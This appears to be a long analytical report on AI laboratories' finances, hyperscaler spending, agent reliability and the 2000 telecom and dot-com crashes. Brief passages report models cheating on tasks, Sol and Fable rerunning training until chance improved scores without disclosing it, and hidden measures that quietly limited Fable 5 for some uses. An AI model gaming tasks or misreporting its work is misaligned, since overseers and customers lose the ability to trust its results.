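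The company has also become richer since the summer. Nolan puts its liquidity at the end of September at $146.6 billion, including an available credit line. In November its share listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was to sell about 97% of the shares and existing holders the rest. Its part of the proceeds would bring its liquidity to roughly $225 billion before fees.

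The table compares those reserves with the commitments, in billions of dollars, under four assumptions: the contracts cover all the compute Anthropic uses; other costs stay at the third-quarter rate of about $18 billion a year; the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion; and the rest falls due evenly, at about $117 billion a year from October 2027.

| Annual revenue | Balance, year to September 2027 | Yearly balance, October 2027 to December 2030 | Reserves run out |
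|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (half the third-quarter rate) | −55 | −101 | mid-2029 |
| 68 (the third-quarter rate) | −21 | −67 | autumn 2030 |
| 136 (twice the third-quarter rate) | +47 | +1 | not before 2031 |

If Anthropic's revenue halved immediately, it could meet its contracts for more than two and a half years without raising more money. If its revenue stopped growing, its reserves would last until autumn 2030. Average revenue of about $71 billion a year, slightly above the third-quarter rate, would be just enough for its reserves to last through the end of 2030. To pay for the contracts from revenue alone, it would need about $135 billion a year from October 2027, twice the third-quarter rate and about 70% more than the annualized revenue that Sacra estimated for the end of October. Doubling its revenue would take six months at its third-quarter growth rate, but three and a half years at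 the rate that total AI spending grew among Ramp's customers in October.

Some of the assumptions favor Anthropic. If the first year's $70.7 billion comes on top of the $451.6 billion, reserves run out a few months sooner when revenue halves and about nine months sooner when it stays flat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments outside the stated total. A credit line may also be hard to use when a company most needs it. However, Anthropic would earn interest on its reserves, and suppliers might agree to postpone deliveries rather than see a large customer default.

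A laboratory that expected to run out of money in 2029 would probably stop signing new contracts for computing power in 2027, and investors who foresaw the same shortfall would demand better terms. Customer disappointment would therefore reduce new contracts first, while computing power from existing contracts kept arriving.

### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI has much less financial room. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's November report *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. If that comparison refers to the third quarter, it implies a loss of more than $13 billion,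 presumably because it includes costs, such as stock-based pay, that the adjusted figure excludes.

If OpenAI lost half its revenue and kept its costs, its quarterly shortfall would grow from $10.9 billion to about $16 billion. If Anthropic lost half its revenue, its shortfall would be about $6 billion, even if it kept all of its short-term compute. More importantly, OpenAI relies on investors every quarter even without a loss of revenue, whereas Anthropic was roughly breaking even before its listing.

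Those investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, investors had committed about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Коммерсантъ's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026). OpenAI lowered its target to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026).

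A month later the round was still open. *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of another Financial Times report, describes demand so weak that OpenAI has extended the deadline and is trying to raise money from existing shareholders. An adviser to wealthy individuals said that none of their clients wanted to take part, which was a first in the adviser's work on AI laboratories. Every earlier OpenAI round since ChatGPT's release had raised more than planned. The company has also postponed its share listing to 2027.

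The missing $10 billion is slightly less than OpenAI's adjusted loss for one quarter, and the full $20 billion would cover less than two quarters. Cash from earlier funding rounds gives the company more time, but outsiders cannot work out how much because it is private and publishes no accounts. Unless its losses shrink or it succeeds in listing its shares, OpenAI will probably have to choose in 2027 between slower growth in computing power and worse terms for its shareholders.

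Failed agents do not explain all of this. OpenAI's revenue grew 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's, yet Anthropic's listing succeeded a few weeks later. Investors seem to care about the size of the losses at least as much as sales growth. Timing also mattered, since Anthropic could publish a strong recent quarter, while OpenAI had flat revenue and an unpopular new model in October and November. Weak sales did affect how much money a laboratory could raise for compute, but some of the money that OpenAI could not attract may have gone to its main rival, which would slow OpenAI more than the field as a whole.

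### What the hyperscalers spend

Hyperscalers own most of the data centers that laboratories use, so they decide how much compute is available to rent. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the accounts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to calculate their combined capital expenditure, which was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier. Together they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. All four have indicated they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total could reach $1 trillion.

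The laboratories' revenue could not cover construction on this scale. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If a single year's construction cost a trillion dollars, divided in the same way, and the buildings lasted 20 years, the equipment and buildings would lose about $126 billion of value each year. That is slightly more than the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about $118 billion.

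Hyperscalers do not expect the laboratories to pay the whole cost. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy told investors that when customers spend on AI, they also buy more of Amazon's ordinary storage, networking and computing. This gives Amazon a second source of income from AI, but widespread disappointment with agents could slow those ordinary sales too.

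For now, the spending depends on profits from advertising, retail and ordinary software, which now cover it with little to spare. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash they generate after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A single quarter reduced the 12-month total by $88 billion, and another drop of that size would make the total negative.

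Alphabet's quarterly figure was minus $9.1 billion, which slightly overstates the problem because the company was also building up stocks of its own AI chips for sale and paying a European Commission fine. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for capacity, inventory, energy and other items, and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together they equal more than five years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

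Companies with negative free cash flow have to use savings, sell shares or borrow. Some of the borrowing happens outside their own accounts. Meta has a 20% share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings once they are ready, in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are providing the other 80%, about $33 billion. They depend on Meta's rent, and Meta has committed to paying it years before it knows how much space it will need.

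Lenders and outside investors influence how much the hyperscalers build, and they care more about whether the borrower can repay than about which company builds the best model. Still, Alphabet and Amazon can borrow far more cheaply than a laboratory can, because lenders know that their other businesses will keep earning money if AI disappoints.

### The summer of 2026 as a partial test

Chip shares fell and customers' spending stalled in the summer of 2026. If spending on computing power closely followed either one, it should have fallen by the autumn.

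The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, lost 12% in two trading days at the beginning of July (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). Investors were moving money from chipmakers to software companies, and the Dow Jones index of large American companies reached a record in the same week. They were changing their minds about who would profit from AI more than about AI itself. Ramp's customers almost stopped increasing their AI spending later, in August and September.

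Hyperscalers did not cut their spending plans in response. According to Fitzgerald's record, their guidance for 2026 was higher in July than in January and barely changed from July to October.

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 175 | 170 |
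| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Only Microsoft reduced its figure, and it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms. A supply shortage caused the cut, so it does not suggest weak demand.

Laboratories also kept signing contracts. Rijo reports that Anthropic raised its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion in its October 26 prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. On October 26, Anthropic also announced a $63 billion deal to lease chips from Broadcom.

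Terms for raising money changed in both directions. In July Slok noted that it had become more expensive to insure some AI companies' debt against default. OpenAI accepted a valuation about 11% lower than it had wanted and still struggled to find buyers. But in November Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the issue price (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. That implies an issue price of about $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that the company had proposed two days before trading began.

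The summer is weak evidence that customers' spending doesn't affect hyperscalers' investment, because customers' spending stalled for only two months and recovered somewhat in October. Hyperscalers had already ordered the chips and started the buildings that make up most of their 2026 spending, and data centers take so long to build that few managers would abandon one because of a slow August. By October only one quarter remained, so the guidance for 2026 could hardly have changed much.

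The four companies could keep a promise to spend more in 2027 without raising their quarterly spending. If they held it at the third-quarter rate, they would spend about $840 billion in 2027, roughly 15% more than they expect to spend in 2026. Amazon's promise of "meaningfully more" and Alphabet's expectation of a significant increase are therefore compatible with much slower growth than the four companies' 84% over the past year. To spend $1 trillion in 2027, they would have to increase quarterly spending further.

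This autumn's fall in chip shares is a harder test, but its effect on spending is not yet known. The PHLX index closed 12.25% lower on November 5 (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026), and Reuters described technology shares as heading for their worst fall since June (*Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade*, 2026). Chip shares lost more than a tenth of their value in two consecutive months for the first time since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). The index then climbed past 10,000 on December 3 but fell 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). The hyperscalers gave their guidance at the end of October, before the worst of this, so their next results, early in 2027, will be the first chance to see whether a long fall in share prices affects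 their plans.

A cut in those results would not prove that failed agents were responsible. Coverage of the November fall focused on worries about how much companies were spending on AI, and weak results at Google, Amazon and Intel had already unsettled investors in October. Those worries would ease if agents earned customers more, but also if chips became cheaper or construction slowed.

### Who could force a cut

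Investors in OpenAI's funding round are closest to forcing a laboratory to spend less, because they could do so by withholding their money for another two or three quarters. If they did, OpenAI could sell shares at a lower price, borrow, or agree with its suppliers to take compute later, but each option would give someone outside the company more influence over its spending.

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders at Meta or Alphabet, or on most matters at Anthropic, where the founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Shareholders can sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new shares. That matters little to Anthropic in the year after a record listing, and matters to hyperscalers only if they have to issue shares instead of borrowing. Hoffman's claim that hyperscalers will not stop until shareholders make them is most plausible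 for Amazon and Microsoft, where ordinary shareholders hold most of the votes.

Lenders often have little reason to worry about loans they have already made, though they can refuse to make more. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the deal if Anthropic defaults. This protects the banks, so they have less need to know whether customers are satisfied with Claude. Broadcom has the most to lose if customers are dissatisfied, but it also earns money by selling the chips.

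The guarantee's value depends on Broadcom's finances. If chip companies' shares keep falling and their borrowing costs rise, lenders may not accept the same protection for the next lease. Anthropic would then have to pay more for compute or offer other security, even if its own sales were growing.

Cloud companies are Anthropic's largest creditors, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own part of it. If Anthropic could not pay, they would probably prefer to delay deliveries and spread out the payments, because a default would leave them with unused data centers and worthless shares. They would have less reason to accept a delay if other customers were waiting for the capacity.

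Some suppliers can withdraw compute even while Anthropic pays its bills. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a May 2026 deal in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two of SpaceX's data centers. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At the full price, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, nearly two-fifths of its third-quarter compute bill. The notice period helps Anthropic if its customers leave, but SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, in one of the same data centers and could want the chips back.

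## What laboratories and their customers do instead

Even if Anthropic lost half its revenue tomorrow, it could continue for more than two and a half years to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Unhappy customers would not soon force it to stop developing new models, but they might push it towards making agents dependable, as the redirection view holds. Laboratories have done a lot of that work since 2025, but it is harder to establish that they did it because agents failed, since they had other reasons to do it.

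### Why failure points to reliability

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a job of 100 independent steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. The table also shows how long a job can be before the agent fails more than 10% of the time.

| Mistakes | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Longest job it finishes at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
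| 1 in 100 steps | 37% | 10 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 90% | 105 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 99% | 1,053 steps |

The first row matches the ten-step limit within which most of the agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* worked.

A laboratory can move an agent down the table by training a model that makes fewer mistakes, and whoever builds the scaffolding can do so by catching mistakes. If checks catch and correct nine mistakes in ten, an agent that errs once in 100 steps performs as if it erred once in 1,000. The furniture shop can easily write a rule that blocks any refund larger than the price of the table, but it needs a model with better judgment to recognize when a customer cracked the leg while moving house.

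A model that scores well on long tasks can still be unreliable on much shorter ones. METR rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it completes half the time. Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche*, a self-published history of recent models, gives a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute, that model would complete 90% of tasks that take a person 44 minutes, and 99% only of tasks that take about four minutes.

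By mid-2026, the length was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that pace, the four minutes would become an hour in about 15 months. Real mistakes are less evenly spread than this estimate assumes, so a company may find its agent dependable on one kind of complaint and unreliable on another.

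### Four responses

Laboratories can change scaffolding quickly because doing so doesn't require training a model. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. In February 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.6 with agent teams and connections to office software, according to Zero Shot Press. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June with an "ultra mode" that delegates work, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

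MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) shows how much scaffolding can add to an unchanged model's performance. GPT-5.6 Sol took a test from the ARC series, which checks whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles. The test's official scaffolding deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. A modified version kept the reasoning and condensed older material. With the modified version, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

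Customers would welcome nearly three times the score at a lower price. But the official scaffolding was a poor starting point, so a company whose agent already keeps a good record of its work should expect a smaller gain. The puzzles also came from the public part of the test, which engineers can use to tune their software.

Scaffolding brings out ability that the model already has, so it can improve the best available system only up to the model's own limits. MINT Research also describes CRUX, a Princeton project that gave agents unpublished research questions and had the original authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the authors rejected the agents' papers. The project found the same failures when it repeated the test with a different model and scaffolding.

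Training for long tasks raises frontier capability more directly. Zero Shot Press reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, improved planning on agent platforms by 18%. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Latent Space. The margin was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work. Sol scored 88.8 against 88.0 for GPT-5.5, a drop in failures of about 7%.

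Agents with higher scores are not always more dependable. OpenAI reports in its own documentation that Sol sometimes cheats, a point made in the headline of Buntz's article. An agent that cheats on a difficult step can score better and still be worse for a customer, who has to find out later that the step was never done.

Cheaper models mainly spread existing capability, though Claude Opus 4.5, which cost 67% less than the previous Opus, was also Anthropic's best model at the time. OpenAI said its smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at around a sixteenth of the cost. OpenAI made this comparison with a rival's model itself, and it covers only one test. If the result holds for a customer's work, the customer could have the cheap model do a job three times, compare the answers and still pay less than a fifth of what Fable would cost. This would improve reliability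 unless the model made the same mistake each time.

Some discoveries that make models cheaper also make better models possible. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown explained this to investors in a November 2026 video transcribed by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Brown calls a method that does the same work with less compute a "compute multiplier". With a fourfold multiplier, a laboratory can train a model with 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use all 100 to get a model that would previously have needed 400. A laboratory that improves efficiency because customers complain about their bills can therefore use the same improvement in frontier research.

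Some laboratories also place their own engineers with customers. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, popularized the practice under the name "forward-deployed engineers", and OpenAI built up its own team during 2025. These engineers connect an agent to the customer's old systems, decide what it may do and write tests for it.

Forrester still saw plenty of need for that work in 2026. Its analyst Hopkins told ITPro that the gap "isn't about models or ambition" but about coordinating, controlling and trusting agents. Getting an existing model working in an insurance office does not make the model more capable, though the engineer may bring back useful examples of how it fails. An engineer can help only a few customers at a time, which suits laboratories that earn most of their business revenue from 1% of businesses.

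### Where customers move their money

Large companies are moving money from ambitious AI projects to narrow automation, according to a December 2026 Forrester report described by Blake (2026) in *Large Enterprises Cut AI Spend After Majority Miss ROI Targets*. Some have abandoned plans to hand all customer service to language models and are instead building smaller systems, often following fixed rules, to track orders and handle basic returns. They say they get fewer calls as a result. Others are automating invoices or the routing of customers' questions to the right department. Managers now set targets such as shortening the average call by 30 seconds.

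Forrester blames costs as well as mistakes. The cost of running customer service pilots rose sharply because prompts became more complex and customers used the systems more than expected. Cleaning and updating the data turned out to be a permanent job. Sellers also understated how hard it was to connect AI to old systems.

The furniture shop could do the same. A tracking page would answer the most common question, where the table is, without a language model. A form with a 30-day limit would handle simple returns, leaving only cases like the cracked leg to the agent. The shop may be better off, but replacing a model with fixed rules reduces the laboratories' combined revenue because they sell fewer tokens.

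Blake's article gives no figure for how much money has moved. Its summary gives the share of projects that miss their targets as 75%, while its text mentions only a majority. A shift toward narrow projects is believable, because Challapally and colleagues found in 2025 that they succeeded more often than broad ones. But companies are not necessarily spending less on AI overall. Blake (2026), in *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds*, reports Gartner's October 2026 finding that only 3% of organizations had met their AI targets for productivity and cost savings, yet 85% planned to increase AI spending in 2027. Forrester had forecast that companies would defer a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending to 2027, so some of the planned increase may be deferred spending.

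Companies that keep using language models are also choosing cheaper ones. Businesses have told Ramp that they set company-wide defaults to limit frontier model use because standard models perform well and cost less. The growth in use came mainly from standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. In August the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived (summarized in Willison, 2026).

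In September frontier models accounted for about 45% of the tokens that Ramp's customers used and 67.7% of their spending, which implies that a frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as a standard one. At those prices, a company that moved a task from a frontier model to a standard one would save about 60% if the task took the same number of tokens. Employees probably still choose frontier models for difficult work, since those models' share of spending rose slightly in October.

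Customer support's share of classified spending on Ramp rose from 0.8% to 13.3%, which seems to contradict Forrester's account that companies were giving up on customer service agents during the same period. One explanation is that many of Ramp's customers are startups, while Forrester describes large enterprises with old systems. Another is that narrow automation can still use a model. A support department that spent nothing on AI in June and now uses a cheap model to sort incoming messages would appear as growth in Ramp's data and as a retreat to narrow automation in Forrester's.

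Kharazian doubts that spending on customer support can by itself bring the laboratories large gains. Engineering departments still spend more than five times as much. Programmers want agents that can work for hours on a difficult problem, which takes a more capable model. A laboratory guided only by customers' spending in October would therefore have put most of its effort into long coding tasks and had a smaller team work on cheap models for support.

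### The laboratory as its own customer

Laboratories' own researchers are also heavy users of agents. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison describes. Over 21 working days, that is $12,600 a month, more than the $10,200 per employee that the heaviest-spending 1% of Ramp's customers reached in October. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Sol did the later training of the smaller Luna model by itself, from a fairly vague prompt.

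A laboratory earns no cash from using its own agents. If 2,000 researchers each used $600 of tokens a day for 250 days a year, the total would be $300 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. A laboratory therefore cannot make up for lost customers by using its own agents more, and it still needs outside money to buy chips.

Laboratories benefit from the results of the research. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of compute spending, a method that did the same work with a tenth less compute would save about $1 billion a quarter. That is about what half a million furniture shops would pay for all their AI at the median rate. Agents already save engineers' time. Brown told investors that adapting Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help.

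Investors hear a great deal about this prospect. Brown says Claude will eventually find compute multipliers by itself, at an accelerating rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the stage at which agents can build and train models "closing the loop" and says its date is unknown. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making this the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A laboratory that believes this has a reason to keep improving its agents even if they disappoint every outside customer.

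Anthropic has already put its research lead ahead of some customers' interests. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added hidden measures that made the model less useful for developing frontier language models. The company expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

How much research agents can do is disputed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (reported in Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. In a separate Anthropic experiment, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about what to try next at difficult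 points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

Outside evidence supports a smaller claim. METR reviewed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase. Readers cannot check the reasoning in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

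Anthropic's August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is compatible with METR's estimate because METR compared Anthropic's pace with the year before, when the company also had less compute, whereas the risk report compared work with and without AI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and asked for a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from text. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

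Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable's method produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up properly disclosed this. Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but did not match SDPO.

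The result weakens Anthropic's 26% figure less than it first appears to. Leading a well-defined piece of engineering is much easier than inventing a training method, and a laboratory needs far more engineering than invention. Epoch also chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and many human teams with the same computing budget would have found nothing as good. Epoch has so far tried only this one invention.

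In other tests, too, agents fell short when they had to design the work themselves. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models had 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning research problems, and all scored below the target. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models earned 65% of the available points on Epoch's own routine work, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

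The misleading write-ups matter more for the redirection argument. If a researcher has to check every result an agent reports, the agent saves much less time. The furniture shop has the same problem when its employees check every refund. Laboratories therefore lose their own researchers' time to unreliable agents, often months before customers get the same model.

### A change of direction, or the same one

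Much of the work on reliability began before customers' disappointment could have caused it. Laboratories were already training models to reason in steps in 2024, before the surveys of failed projects appeared. The tasks that models could complete also kept getting longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The laboratories wanted agents that could work alone for a long time because such agents could help build the next model.

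Customers have had more influence on prices and products. Competition for customers probably explains why Anthropic cut the price of Opus, but the stall in business spending cannot, because it came months later. OpenAI had a clearer commercial reason to improve what it sold. Its annualized revenue rose 35% in the first weeks of the third quarter of 2026, after GPT-5.6 came out, according to Financial Times figures reported by Willison. A laboratory that can win back revenue that quickly has a strong reason to listen to complaints. Placing engineers with customers is the most direct response, because laboratories would hardly need to do it if their agents worked without help.

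Figures on how laboratories divide their research compute would help settle the question. If the share going to long tasks and checking rose after a period of cancellations, while other work shrank, customers would probably have changed the direction of research. Anthropic included compute allocation among the three measurements it proposed in September 2026 and published a first snapshot. Later snapshots could show whether the allocation changes.

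The evidence so far suggests that laboratories would have done most of the reliability research anyway. Disappointed customers probably made them do more to cut prices and help companies install agents. Those efforts take some people and chips away from frontier work, but demand for more capable agents remains strong among coding customers and the laboratories' own researchers. That demand would weaken if companies replaced agents with rules-based software on a large scale. Better models might not win those customers back, because a shop that can track its orders with a simple web page has little reason to pay for a model.

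## What the telecom and dot-com crashes did to investment and to technical progress

Disappointed customers have so far changed AI prices and products more than they have changed investment. The two crashes that began in 2000 show more clearly what a large fall in investment does to a technology. In one, telecommunications carriers had borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, and in the other, investors had bought shares in young internet and computer companies. People often call both "the dot-com bubble", and the same exaggerated beliefs about the internet's growth fed both. But the first relied heavily on lenders and the second mostly on shareholders, and this difference affected research.

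### The telecom crash

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the US boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. New technology and new regulation had made the market very hard to forecast, and most forecasts were badly wrong. Carriers spent more than $100 billion on fiber between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025).

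The most damaging forecast was that internet traffic doubled about every three months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T's research laboratories, traced one version, a doubling every 100 days, to an April 1998 paper from the US Commerce Department (Odlyzko 2010, *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list). The department credited UUNET, a large internet carrier, but cited a paper by another company, Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell. UUNET belonged to the carrier WorldCom, so the government was repeating a figure from a business that gained if people believed it.

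If Internet traffic had doubled every three months from 1994 to 2000, it would have doubled 24 times and grown about 17-million-fold, as Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet growth*. His later talk, *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, estimates that traffic on American backbone networks rose from 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 to between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000, or roughly 1,200- to 2,100-fold. By the same estimates, traffic grew about 90-fold between 1994 and 1996, close to doubling every four months, which shows why people believed the myth of three-month doubling. From 1997 traffic only doubled each year, but forecasters kept using the old rate.

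They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network, though the internet was a small part of it. The table shows the effect of four years of growth at typical rates, with total use in late 1997 set to 100.

| Use of US long-distance networks | Late 1997 | Growth per year | Late 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
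| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand for network capacity grew about fourfold. Over the same years, carriers increased their miles of fiber about fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colors of light down one strand let each strand carry about 100 times as much traffic. Together, these changes raised the capacity the networks could offer about 500-fold. If each kind of use had kept growing at its old rate, total demand would have caught up with that capacity in about 2010.

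By one count in 2002, carriers were using only 2.7% of the fiber they had installed. The price of bandwidth had fallen by about 65% a year for two years, or 88% in all. At that rate, a carrier whose traffic doubled in a year would still have lost 30% of its revenue, so even the internet's real growth could not support the industry.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt even though it correctly forecast that demand would double each year. It had assumed that competitors would struggle to get the special fiber, cable-laying ships and permits, but competitors who believed demand was growing even faster got all of them. On land, according to Lightwave's *The most important story of the last 30 years*, eight carriers concentrated on the same five routes, and each one's business plan required 60% of the market. Together, the plans required almost five times the business that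 existed.

Most of the long-haul carriers filed for bankruptcy, including WorldCom in 2002 after an accounting scandal. Worldwide, the industry had built up more than $1 trillion in debt and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to the Columbia University economist Noam (2006). Its capital investment fell by half. It stabilized in 2004 and then recovered, but not to the level of the boom.

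The slump in business investment in information technology as a whole was shorter. In the United States, spending on computers, communications equipment and software grew by an average of 24% a year after inflation between 1995 and 2000. It fell by nearly 11% in 2001, rose slightly in 2002 and grew by 21% in 2003. It was then above its 2000 level, but still more than 40% below what it would have been if it had kept growing by 24% a year.

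### The dot-com crash

The index of the Nasdaq exchange, where most young technology companies list their shares, rose from 1,574 at the start of 1998 to 4,186 two years later. It briefly passed 5,000 in 2000, then fell nearly 80% to about 1,100 by August 2002. Brown and Petersen (2007), in *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, show how this affected companies' ability to raise money in six American industries, including computers, electronic components and drugs. Firms in these industries that had listed since 1970 sold $8.5 billion of new shares in 1998, $45.3 billion in 2000 and $7.9 billion in 2002, all in 2000 dollars. Venture capital, which funds companies before they list, fell by roughly four-fifths between 2000 and 2003.

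The typical young technology firm in the study listed with a debt ratio close to zero, because its main assets were research and ideas, which lenders do not accept as security. Over the next five years, it raised more by selling further shares than it earned from its business. Unlike carriers, which failed when they could not pay their lenders, a young technology firm could run out of cash without any debt if nobody would buy its next batch of shares.

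Most internet startups of the period are gone, but some survivors became very large. Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) quotes Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech: "The dot-com bust happened, but we have Amazon." The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google, another survivor, in early 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated search, and the stake was worth $4 billion in 2005. A partner at Bessemer, also a well-known venture firm, passed up a chance to meet Google's founders.

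*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tested whether Google was typical of the startups that booms produce. It followed 12,285 American startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in a busy quarter for venture capital had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those funded in a quiet one. But among the startups that reached the stock market, those funded in a busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on their first day of trading, and they had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

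A boom might coincide with better ideas, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for a cause of busy quarters unrelated to ideas. Pension funds and university endowments invest in both venture funds and buyout funds, which buy established companies. Venture funds usually had more to spend one to two years after buyout funds had raised a lot of money. The startups that got this extra money showed the same pattern even more strongly. Plentiful cash therefore seems to lead investors, especially experienced ones, to take bigger risks on more original companies.

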